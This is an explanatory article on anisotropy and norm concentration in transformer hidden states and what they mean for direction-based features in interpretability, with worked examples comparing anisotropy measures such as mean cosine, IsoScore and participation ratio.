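# Anisotropy and norm concentration in transformer hidden states, and what they mean for features defined as directions

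## What are the direction and the norm of a hidden state, and what is a feature in this picture?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often well over a thousand, that it updates layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. It is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, called its norm. Researchers have reported that the hidden states of unrelated words tend to point in roughly the same direction, which is called anisotropy. They have also reported that norms often differ little between tokens at the same layer and position, which is called norm concentration.

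These facts matter mostly for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Many of its tools rely on the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states, and the concept's strength as a size along that direction. Whether crowded directions and similar lengths cause problems for these tools depends on what exactly "direction" and "size" mean.

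### One token through two layers

Suppose a toy model with only two dimensions processes the sentence "they sat on the river bank". It first looks up the token "bank" in a table and gets the vector (1, 2). Apart from any information about position, this starting vector would be the same in a sentence about money.

Layer 1 has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, here from "river" to "bank", and outputs the vector (2, 0). The model adds this to the current vector for "bank" and gets (3, 2). Then the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately, outputs (0, 2), and the sum becomes (3, 4), the hidden state of "bank" after layer 1. In layer 2, the attention sublayer adds (1, 5) and the MLP adds (1, 3), so the hidden state after layer 2 is (5, 12).

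The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. With $a_k$ for the attention output of layer $k$ and $m_k$ for the MLP output, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

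Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting it. So if an early sublayer adds roughly the same vector to every token's hidden state, that vector stays in all the later hidden states unless a later sublayer adds its opposite.

### Splitting a vector into norm and direction

Any hidden state other than zero factors into a length and a direction:

$$h = r\,u, \qquad r = \lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}, \qquad u = h / r.$$

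Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $r$ is the norm, and $u$ is the direction, a vector that has length one and so lies on the unit sphere. For "bank", the norm after layer 1 is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). After layer 2, the norm is 13 and the direction is about (0.38, 0.92).

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert} = u \cdot u'.$$

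Suppose that after layer 1 the hidden state of "bank" is (3, 4), that of "shore" is (4, 3) and that of "tax" is (−4, 3). The cosine similarity of "bank" and "shore" is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine similarity of "bank" and "tax" is 0, which corresponds to a right angle. A fourth token with hidden state (6, 8) would have a similarity of exactly 1 with "bank", even though its vector is twice as long, because cosine similarity divides out the norms.

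Two random directions in a plane often form a small angle, but in 4,096 dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically within 0.02 or 0.03 of zero. So if unrelated hidden states in a real model have an average cosine similarity of, for instance, 0.5, chance can't explain it.

### What the sublayers read

The account so far leaves out a step. As Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Re-Introducing LayerNorm*, point out, a stream that keeps accumulating vectors tends to grow in norm, and transformers therefore rescale it before each sublayer reads it. In most current language models the order is

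$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}(N_1(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell)), \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the rescaling operations. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm. The rescaling applies to the copy that the sublayer reads, while the stream itself goes on with its norm intact. Many models apply one more rescaling at the very end, before they turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token.

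The rescaling comes in two common versions. LayerNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the entries of a single hidden state and returns

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2}.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are learned and identical for all tokens, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gupta and colleagues interpret the steps before $g$ and $b$ geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the component of $h$ along $\mathbf{1}$, and dividing by $\sigma$ rescales what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$. For $h$ = (1, 3, 5, 7), the mean is 4, the standard deviation is about 2.24, and the result is about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34),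 whose length is 2, the square root of 4. Doubling $h$ to (2, 6, 10, 14) gives the same result.

RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}} = g \odot \sqrt{d}\,u.$$

The right-hand side contains the direction $u$ but not the norm $r$. The norm can still matter in other ways, because the residual stream carries it forward. In practice, LayerNorm and RMSNorm may differ less than their formulas suggest. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained with RMSNorm already produce hidden states nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction would remove little from them.

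Interpretability work often drops these operations from its equations. Barez and colleagues also drop them, arguing that for a fixed input the rescaling is approximately a linear map times a single number. In RMSNorm, however, that number is $\sqrt{d}/r$, which changes from token to token with the norm $r$. Norm concentration reduces this variation. If all tokens at a layer had the same norm, the number would be constant and RMSNorm would be an ordinary linear map on them.

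### Features as directions

"Feature" has no settled definition, but the working definition is a part of the model's internal representation that corresponds to a concept, such as "this text is in French", and affects what the model does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) popularised the idea that each feature has its own direction. Its example comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as it would be if gender and royalty were each a direction that can be added or subtracted.

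This is the linear representation hypothesis. Written out, with $\varphi_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ (a vector of length one) and $\alpha_i$ for its strength,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i.$$

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two claims that often share a name. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The strong form is that all or the vast majority of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and he warns that a long list of successes for the weak form does little to establish the strong one. That seems right, because people who search with linear tools will mostly find linear features.

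The weak form is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a defender can always reply that a given counterexample was not among the "some". They recommend making the claim about one feature, in one model, at one location, on one dataset. They also insist on treating as separate questions whether a linear formula can recover the feature from the hidden state and whether the model uses the feature there. The strong form has well-documented exceptions. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

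Another ambiguity matters more for questions about magnitude. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated "a feature is one-dimensional" with "a feature behaves linearly in the mathematical sense". He regards the second as the deeper claim. It means that the vectors of features present together add, and that a feature's vector gets longer but keeps its meaning when the feature is more intense. On this account, a feature is a ray from some zero point, and points farther along the ray represent more of the same thing.

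That second part is an assumption, and it could be false even if features are directions in a looser sense. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggests that some features may be "value-coding", meaning that the position along a direction encodes a particular value, such as a coordinate, rather than an intensity. A position of 2 would then not mean "twice as much" as a position of 1.

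The choice of geometry also matters. Stretching the space along one axis keeps straight lines straight but changes the angles between them. So a claim that a concept lies along a line remains true after the stretch, but a claim that two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.3 does not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that the evidence for the hypothesis depends on a way of measuring angles and distances, but the hypothesis itself does not.

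### Two meanings of magnitude

"Magnitude" can mean the norm of the whole hidden state or the feature coefficient, which is the size of the state's component along one feature's direction. People easily conflate the two, which causes a lot of confusion about features that "differ only in magnitude."

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, writes the split as

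$$h = h_\perp + \alpha\varphi, \qquad \alpha = \varphi \cdot h,$$

where $h_\perp$ is everything in the hidden state that is perpendicular to the feature. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $\varphi$, two identities follow:

$$\alpha = r\cos\theta, \qquad r^2 = \alpha^2 + \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2.$$

Let the feature's direction be the first axis, $\varphi$ = (1, 0), and consider four hidden states.

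| Hidden state | Norm | Coefficient along φ | Cosine similarity with φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 12) | 13 | 5 | 0.38 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |

Between the first row and the second, the norm falls from 13 to 5 while the coefficient stays at 5. From the second row to the last, the norm stays at 5 and the coefficient drops to 3.

In a large model, a feature's coefficient has even less effect on the norm, because any one feature is usually a small part of the hidden state. If everything perpendicular to the feature has length 100 and the coefficient doubles from 5 to 10, the norm rises from 100.1 to 100.5, a change of less than half a percent that almost any measurement of norms would miss. The cosine similarity with $\varphi$ rises from 0.050 to 0.100. RMSNorm would preserve this doubling almost unchanged, but it would erase a doubling of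 the entire hidden state, which doubles every coefficient and changes no angles.

So similar norms across tokens do not imply similar coefficients. Even if all of a model's hidden states had the same norm, a feature's meaning could still depend on its coefficient, provided that other components changed to compensate. A change in the coefficient would then appear as a small rotation of the whole state. A fixed norm would determine the coefficient only if the feature made up nearly the entire hidden state.

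A hidden state's component along a feature's direction can differ from that feature's coefficient. A model may hold many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and then their directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 units of the first and 5 of the second gives the hidden state (5, 4). Its component along the first feature is 5, of which 2 come from the first feature and 3 from the second. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, accordingly treat "the model stores features linearly" and "a linear formula can read them back" as two separate claims. Anything else that overlaps with the feature's direction also contributes to the component, including a vector that nearly all tokens have in common.

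### The two basic tools

A linear probe is a formula of the form $Wh + b$ that researchers fit to labelled hidden states. It predicts from a new hidden state $h$ whether, or how strongly, a chosen feature is present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels to reconstruct each hidden state $h$ from a few parts. Its encoder computes a code $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The code typically has several times as many entries as $h$, nearly all of them zero for any one token. The decoder multiplies each active entry by the direction assigned to it and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the code, weighted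 by $\lambda$. Designers usually fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match, without making the code any sparser. With this constraint, the decoder stores only directions and the code contains all the magnitudes.

Both tools assume the linear picture, which does not specify how hidden states are spread over the sphere or how long they are. If the states fill only a narrow cone, even unrelated states have high cosine similarity, and the differences that carry meaning are small angles around a large common component. If their norms are also nearly equal, length distinguishes few tokens, and a feature that depends on magnitude has to be expressed through a coefficient. Under these conditions, what can a method based on directions detect, and what can it miss?

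## How is anisotropy measured, and what does each measure miss?

Researchers use "anisotropy" for two properties of a set of hidden states. The set may lie to one side of the origin, so that all its vectors share a component, or most of its variance may lie in a few directions. Some measures depend only on the first property, some only on the second, and some on both. Two papers can therefore report opposite results for the same layer and both be correct.

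An artificial example separates the two properties. Let every hidden state have 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, and let

$$h = m + z,$$

where $m$ is a constant vector of length 34 and $z$ is Gaussian noise, different for each token, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The noise favours no direction. Its length is always close to $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, and because it is nearly perpendicular to $m$, the norm of $h$ is close to $\sqrt{34^2 + 768} \approx 43.9$. Call this the offset cloud.

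### The mean cosine and the cone

The most common measure is the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs,

$$C = \mathbb{E}[\cos(h, h')].$$

An average cosine near 0 means that two random hidden states are on average perpendicular, and a value near 1 means that nearly all of them point the same way. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, computed this average for each layer of the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and took high values as a sign that the hidden states occupy a narrow cone. The paper also used the average as a baseline for judging how similar a word's hidden states are across sentences. If they have an average cosine of 0.95, they look almost identical, but if the hidden states of random words average 0.99, they are less alike than those of a random pair.

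The cone can be made exact. Write $u$ and $u'$ for the directions of two independently drawn hidden states. For independent draws, the expected dot product is the dot product of the expectations, so

$$C = \mathbb{E}[u \cdot u'] = \mathbb{E}[u] \cdot \mathbb{E}[u'] = \lVert \bar u \rVert^2, \qquad \bar u = \mathbb{E}[u].$$

The mean cosine is the squared length of the average unit vector. The natural axis of the cone is $\bar u / \lVert \bar u \rVert$, and the average cosine between a hidden state and this axis is $\bar u \cdot \bar u / \lVert \bar u \rVert = \lVert \bar u \rVert = \sqrt{C}$. A typical hidden state therefore lies at an angle of about

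$$\theta = \arccos \sqrt{C}$$

from the axis. A mean cosine of 0.6 corresponds to about 39 degrees, and one of 0.99 to about 6 degrees.

In the offset cloud, the mean of the unit vectors has length 34/43.9 = 0.775, which gives a mean cosine of 0.60. Nearly all of these hidden states lie at 39 degrees from the mean direction, give or take three or four degrees, so they lie near the surface of a cone whose interior is almost empty. Two of them are typically 53 degrees apart. A 39-degree cone would be wide in three dimensions, but in 768 dimensions it covers less than one part in $10^{150}$ of the unit sphere.

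*CASE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, plots the cosine of each vector with the mean vector, which shows the spread of angles as well as the average. A sharp peak near 1 indicates a narrow cone.

What counts as a high cosine depends on the dimension $d$, as *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) points out, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. The cosine between two isotropic Gaussian vectors has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.25 in 16 dimensions and 0.036 in 768.

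The identity also shows that the mean cosine depends on the hidden states only through $\bar u$. If half of them point in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the mean cosine is about zero even though they all lie on one line. The average also retains no local information. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), which reports the mean cosine together with a variance-based score, describes the cosine as capturing local separability between individual vectors, but this is true only of the cosine for a single pair.

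A close relative is the ratio of the norm of the mean to the mean norm,

$$M = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[h] \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The ratio $M$ is near 1 when a shared mean vector dominates and near 0 when the hidden states cancel out. If all norms are equal, $M = \lVert \bar u \rVert = \sqrt{C}$, so $M$ and the mean cosine $C$ are the same measure on different scales, although *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) presents them as complementary. In the offset cloud, $M$ is 0.775. The lowest values Diera and colleagues found across CodeLlama's layers, a cosine of 0.74 and a ratio of 0.85, fit this relation almost exactly, since the square root of 0.74 is 0.86.

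The two measures diverge when norms differ a lot, because $M$ gives long vectors more weight. Suppose 999 tokens have norm 1 and random directions, and one token, perhaps an attention sink, has norm 1,000. The mean vector has length about 1 and the mean norm is about 2, so $M$ is about 0.5. The mean cosine is near zero, because the long vector counts as only one direction among a thousand.

### Measures built on variance

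The second family of measures centres the hidden states by subtracting their mean vector $\mu$, then uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top]$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance. A cloud is isotropic in this sense if all the eigenvalues are equal. The offset cloud is perfectly isotropic because its covariance matrix is the identity matrix.

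The simplest such measure is the share of variance in the first principal component,

$$A = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

The top principal component's share of the total variance ranges from $1/d$, when variance is equal in all directions, to 1, when all the points lie on a line. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses this share as its anisotropy score, and *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) calls it "spectral anisotropy". For the offset cloud it is 1/768, or 0.0013.

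Some papers, including Ethayarajh's, compute the same ratio on the raw vectors, without centring them first. The first "component" of the offset cloud is then the offset itself, with an average squared length of 34² + 1 = 1,157 out of a total of 1,924, a share of 0.60. This agrees with the mean cosine because both numbers are essentially the offset's share of the squared norm. The reported "variance explained by the first component" can therefore be 0.0013 or 0.60 for the same cloud, depending on whether the vectors were centred.

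The participation ratio uses all of the eigenvalues:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly $k$. Variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. A higher value means that more directions carry substantial variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a soft lower bound on the rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Some papers instead use the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the eigenvalues rather than the sum of their squares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the effective rank is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues. For the offset cloud, the participation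 ratio is 768 with centring and 2.8 without.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a score between 0 (a line) and 1 (equal variance in all directions). Their algorithm puts the eigenvalues in a vector, rescales it to length $\sqrt d$, and measures its distance from the vector of all ones. It divides this distance by the largest possible one, $\sqrt{2(d - \sqrt d)}$, to get the "isotropy defect" $\delta$. The final score is

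$$\iota = \frac{\left(d - \delta^2(d - \sqrt d)\right)^2 - d}{d(d-1)}.$$

This looks like a new quantity, but Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, show that the algebra collapses to

$$\iota = \frac{PR - 1}{d - 1}.$$

The derivation is for a later variant, IsoScore\*, but the same steps work for the original. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a paper that reports both is reporting the same measurement on two scales.

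For the offset cloud, IsoScore is 1 while the mean cosine is 0.60. Centring the cloud brings the mean cosine to zero and leaves IsoScore unchanged. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the mean cosine does not measure isotropy. That follows from their definition, equal variance in all directions, but Ethayarajh defines isotropy as uniform direction as seen from the origin, and by that definition the offset cloud is anisotropic. IsoScore passes all six of Rudman and colleagues' tests and the mean cosine passes only one, but this doesn't show which definition is right, because they derived the tests from their own. The first test, for example, requires the score to stay the same when the cloud is shifted. An offset is a real property of hidden states and affects anyone who compares them by cosine similarity, so it makes sense to report offset and variance separately.

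### How many hidden states each measure needs

Variance-based measures have a practical weakness that the mean cosine lacks: they need many hidden states. For Gaussian data, the participation ratio of a sample of $n$ vectors is roughly given by

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{PR} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

A sample of 768 vectors from the offset cloud would give a participation ratio of about 384 and an IsoScore of about 0.5, although the true IsoScore is 1. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) demonstrates this error on a 768-dimensional Gaussian whose true score is 0.86. By the approximation above, a sample of 700 points from that Gaussian would score about 0.44.

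Rudman and Eickhoff introduced IsoScore\* as the remedy. It mixes the covariance $\Sigma_X$ of the small sample with a covariance $\Sigma_S$ from a much larger one,

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1 - \zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S,$$

and computes the score from the eigenvalues of the mixture. With $\zeta = 0$ it equals IsoScore. With suitable mixing it was far more stable at 700 points, which makes it usable on the small batches of data that a model processes in training.

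The mean cosine doesn't need a large sample. The average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, whatever the dimension. Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 pairs and found models "much more isotropic" by this measure than earlier papers had. They attributed the difference to the earlier papers' samples, some as small as 1,000 pairs. But a standard error that small can't explain a large difference, so the choice of texts or tokens seems a likelier cause.

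### The partition function

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a measure for older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. For a unit vector $c$, let

$$Z(c) = \sum_h \exp(c \cdot h), \qquad I = \frac{\min_{\lVert c \rVert = 1} Z(c)}{\max_{\lVert c \rVert = 1} Z(c)}.$$

$I$ is 1 if the vectors are distributed the same way in every direction, because $Z$ is then constant, and near 0 if many long vectors cluster around some directions. In the expansion of the exponential, the first-order term depends only on the mean vector and the second-order term depends on the spread of the singular values, so the measure mixes the two kinds of anisotropy.

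In the offset cloud, $Z$ is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot m + \tfrac12)$, so it is largest when $c$ points along $m$ and smallest when $c$ points the opposite way. Here $I = e^{-68}$, which is practically zero, and centring the cloud raises $I$ to 1. So for this cloud the partition measure agrees with the mean cosine, even though its definition also involves the variance.

Checking every unit vector is impossible, so Mu and Viswanath check only the eigenvectors of the uncentred data matrix. These include only one of the two opposite directions along the offset cloud's axis, so the shortcut would give $e^{-34}$ here instead of the exact $e^{-68}$. Both values are practically zero, but the gap shows how rough the approximation can be. Unlike all the measures above, the score also depends on scale. Doubling the length of every vector in the offset cloud would lower the exact score from $e^{-68}$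 to $e^{-136}$ without changing any angle. Comparing scores between models whose hidden states have different norms is therefore risky.

### One coordinate with a very large variance

If we remove the offset and raise the variance of the first coordinate to 1,157, leaving the others at 1, we get what I'll call the stretched cloud. With this variance, each coordinate has the same average squared value as it would in the offset cloud if $m$ lay along the first coordinate.

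| Measure | Offset cloud | Offset cloud after centring | Stretched cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Norm of mean / mean norm | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| First-component share, uncentred | 0.60 | 0.0013 | 0.60 |
| First-component share, centred | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.60 |
| Participation ratio, centred | 768 | 768 | 2.8 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Partition function | about 0 | 1 | about 0 |

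The mean cosine between pairs of vectors in the stretched cloud is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The pairs are still far from perpendicular, with an absolute cosine that averages about a third. Uncentred variance can't distinguish the offset cloud from the stretched one.

When a cloud has both an offset and unequal variances, the two families of measures can indicate opposite changes in anisotropy. If the offset stays at 34 and a coordinate perpendicular to it is given a variance of 1,157, IsoScore falls from 1 to 0.002, indicating extreme anisotropy. The mean cosine also falls, from 0.60 to about 0.43, which is usually interpreted as less anisotropy. It falls because the added variance tilts the hidden states away from their shared axis. A coordinate with a large variance can therefore partly mask a cone in measurements of mean cosine.

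### The amount of anisotropy and its location

Bernas and colleagues also criticise IsoScore\* for measuring how much spectral anisotropy there is but not in which directions. The closed form contains only eigenvalues, so two clouds with the same eigenvalues but entirely different principal components get the same score.

Bernas and colleagues give an example with four dimensions, whose variances are 100, 10, 1 and 0.001. Its IsoScore\* is 0.073. The first two directions carry 99.1% of the variance, but removing them lowers the score because the remaining variances, 1 and 0.001, are even more unequal. (They give the new value as 0.002. Their formula gives 0.0007 if $d$ stays at 4, as they specify, and 0.002 if $d$ is 2.) A rise or fall in the score after removing some directions therefore doesn't show whether those directions carried the anisotropy. For this reason, their experiments on training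 gradients add tests that compare a chosen set of directions with sets of the same size perpendicular to it.

The same criticism applies to the participation ratio and the first-component share, which also depend only on eigenvalues. Similarly, the mean cosine gives the length of $\bar u$ but not its direction. An offset of 34 in a single coordinate and an offset of 1.23 in each of the 768 coordinates produce the same numbers throughout the table above. Finding a rogue dimension requires examining the means and variances of individual coordinates.

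### Clusters and curvature

Mean cosine and IsoScore can both miss extreme clustering. Suppose the data form 1,536 tight clusters of equal size, two on each of the 768 axes, at distances of 27.7 on either side of the origin. The mean is zero and the variance of every coordinate is about 1. The mean cosine is about 0 and IsoScore is about 1, as for pure noise. The exact partition function does differ from its value for noise, because its exponential gives enormous weight to a cluster that lies along $c$. Rudman and colleagues give a milder example of IsoScore's limitation, in which a Gaussian ball and a uniformly filled cube both score 1.

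Estimates of intrinsic dimension address a different problem, that hidden states may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Razzhigaev and colleagues use a method called TwoNN. For each point, it takes the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the two nearest neighbours and forms the ratio $\rho = r_2/r_1$. If the points fill $D$ dimensions with locally even density, the fraction of points with a ratio below $\rho$ is

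$$F(\rho) = 1 - \rho^{-D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log(1 - F(\rho)) = D \log \rho.$$

The slope of a straight line through the observed values estimates the local dimension, $D$. In two dimensions, the median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is 1.41. In 100 dimensions it is 1.007, because volume grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. A low estimate means that the hidden states vary in few ways locally.

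Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, because their variance is equal in two directions, but their intrinsic dimension is 1. A gap between the two estimates can therefore indicate curvature. However, intrinsic dimension hardly reacts to uneven variance. Using another neighbour-based estimator, Rudman and colleagues got 2.0 for a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud whether the ratio of its variances was 1, 3 or 75. The estimate was also too low for isotropic Gaussians in many dimensions, where neighbours are too sparse.

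On real hidden states, these estimates can differ by an order of magnitude. Bernas and colleagues applied several of them to Pythia-410M after reducing its activations to 600 concept directions. For a middle layer late in training, a graph-based estimate of intrinsic dimension was 24, TwoNN gave 68 and the effective rank was 204. In the last layer, the effective rank was the lowest of the three at 2.2, while the graph-based estimate was 5 and TwoNN gave about 12. Bernas and colleagues describe the effective rank as well above the other two throughout training, which doesn't fit these last-layer values. A few directions with very large variance would put the effective rank below the other two, because they lower it without removing the smaller variations that determine distances between neighbours.

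| Measure | Offset | Few dominant directions | Clusters | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | Yes | No; can fall as they grow | No | No |
| Norm of mean / mean norm | Yes, with extra weight on long vectors | No | No | No |
| First-component share, uncentred | Yes | Yes, but mixed with the offset | No | No |
| First-component share, centred | No | Yes, mainly a single one | Only if they lie along one line | No |
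| Partition function | Yes | Yes, but mixed with the offset | Sometimes | No |
| Participation ratio, IsoScore, IsoScore\* (centred) | No | Yes, but not which ones | Only if they span few directions | No |
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | No | Hardly | No; measures the dimension within them | Only in comparison with the participation ratio |

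## How narrow is the cone in real models, and how much of it comes from a shared offset or a few coordinates?

Ethayarajh's comparison of three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, made the narrow cone a standard image. ELMo is an older recurrent network with two layers above its input layer, and BERT and GPT-2 are 12-layer transformers. BERT uses context from both sides of a token, while GPT-2 uses only earlier tokens. Ethayarajh took sentences from the SemEval semantic similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016 because the same words recur there in different contexts. He kept only words with at least five different contexts and estimated each layer's mean cosine from 1,000 randomly sampled words.

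In GPT-2, the mean cosine was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. So a typical hidden state lay about 39 degrees from the shared axis in the middle layers and only a few degrees from it at the end. The mean cosine also tended to rise with depth in BERT and ELMo, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters and ignores the context, had a mean cosine near zero.

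Ethayarajh subtracted the layer's mean cosine from each similarity before interpreting it. With this correction, occurrences of the same word became less alike in higher layers of all three models. The first principal component of a word's hidden states explained, on average, less than 5% of their variance, so these models don't just assign each word one of a few stored vectors. In GPT-2, two words from the same sentence were no more alike than two random words.

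The subtraction corrects for a shared offset only in part. Write each hidden state as $h = m + z$, where $m$ is the layer's mean vector and $z$ is the token's deviation from it. If all norms are equal and the deviations are perpendicular to $m$, then

$$\cos(h, h') = C + (1 - C)\cos(z, z'),$$

where $C$ is the mean cosine. The offset adds $C$ to every similarity, and it also shrinks the differences between similarities by a factor of $1 - C$. Subtracting $C$ undoes only the first effect. Suppose two deviations have a cosine of 0.5. With $C = 0.6$, the hidden states have a cosine of 0.8, which the correction turns into 0.2. With $C = 0.99$, they have a cosine of 0.995, and the corrected value is 0.005. Ethayarajh describes GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific because corrected similarities there are close to zero. But no corrected similarity can exceed $1 - C$, so with a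 baseline near 1 they had to be close to zero.

### The profile across layers depends on the measure

Later papers found different profiles across layers, largely because they measured different quantities. Razzhigaev and colleagues computed the first component's share of the centred variance on Wikipedia text. This share changed little from layer to layer in encoders, which process text in both directions, as BERT does. It rose towards the middle layers and then fell in a bell curve in decoders, which process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. The decoders included GPT-J, Llama 2, Falcon and OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters.

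Rudman and colleagues found that IsoScore stayed below 0.18 for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. A score of 0.18 in 768 dimensions corresponds to a participation ratio of about 139. The score did not fall significantly with depth, so anisotropy showed neither a rise nor a bell-shaped curve across layers. The researchers conclude that such models do not necessarily occupy a narrow cone, but IsoScore can't settle that question because it does not measure the shared offset.

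The three measures therefore follow different profiles across GPT-2's layers. Mean cosine can rise towards the last layer while the first-component share peaks in the middle, because only mean cosine reflects the offset. The bell-shaped share is also compatible with a flat IsoScore, although both depend only on the eigenvalues, because a first-component share of $A$ limits the participation ratio to at most $1/A^2$. In 768 dimensions, a share of 0.5 therefore caps IsoScore at 0.004 and a share of 0.9 caps it at 0.0003, and both values would look like zero on a plot from 0 to 1.

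A few tokens can also produce a peak in the first component's share of the variance. If one token in 1,000 has a norm of 1,000 and the others have a norm of 30, that one token accounts for about half of the total variance. The first token of a text often has an extremely large norm in middle layers. Unless researchers exclude such tokens, a rise and fall in the first component's share across layers may reflect them more than it reflects ordinary tokens.

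Mean cosines are also high in models that process bytes or characters instead of words and word pieces. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports clearly raised values in at least one layer of every language model tested on a Wikipedia-based corpus. The values seemed even higher in the byte- and character-based models ByT5 and CANINE-c than in the others.

The best-known exception is Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI built for research on training. Machina and Mercer reported in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) that the large Pythia models are isotropic, and linked this to the final LayerNorm. Pythia looks ordinary by other measures. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' data, Pythia-2.8B's first-component share grew during training and then levelled off, much as it did in Bloom-3B, another decoder.

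### Transformers and state-space models

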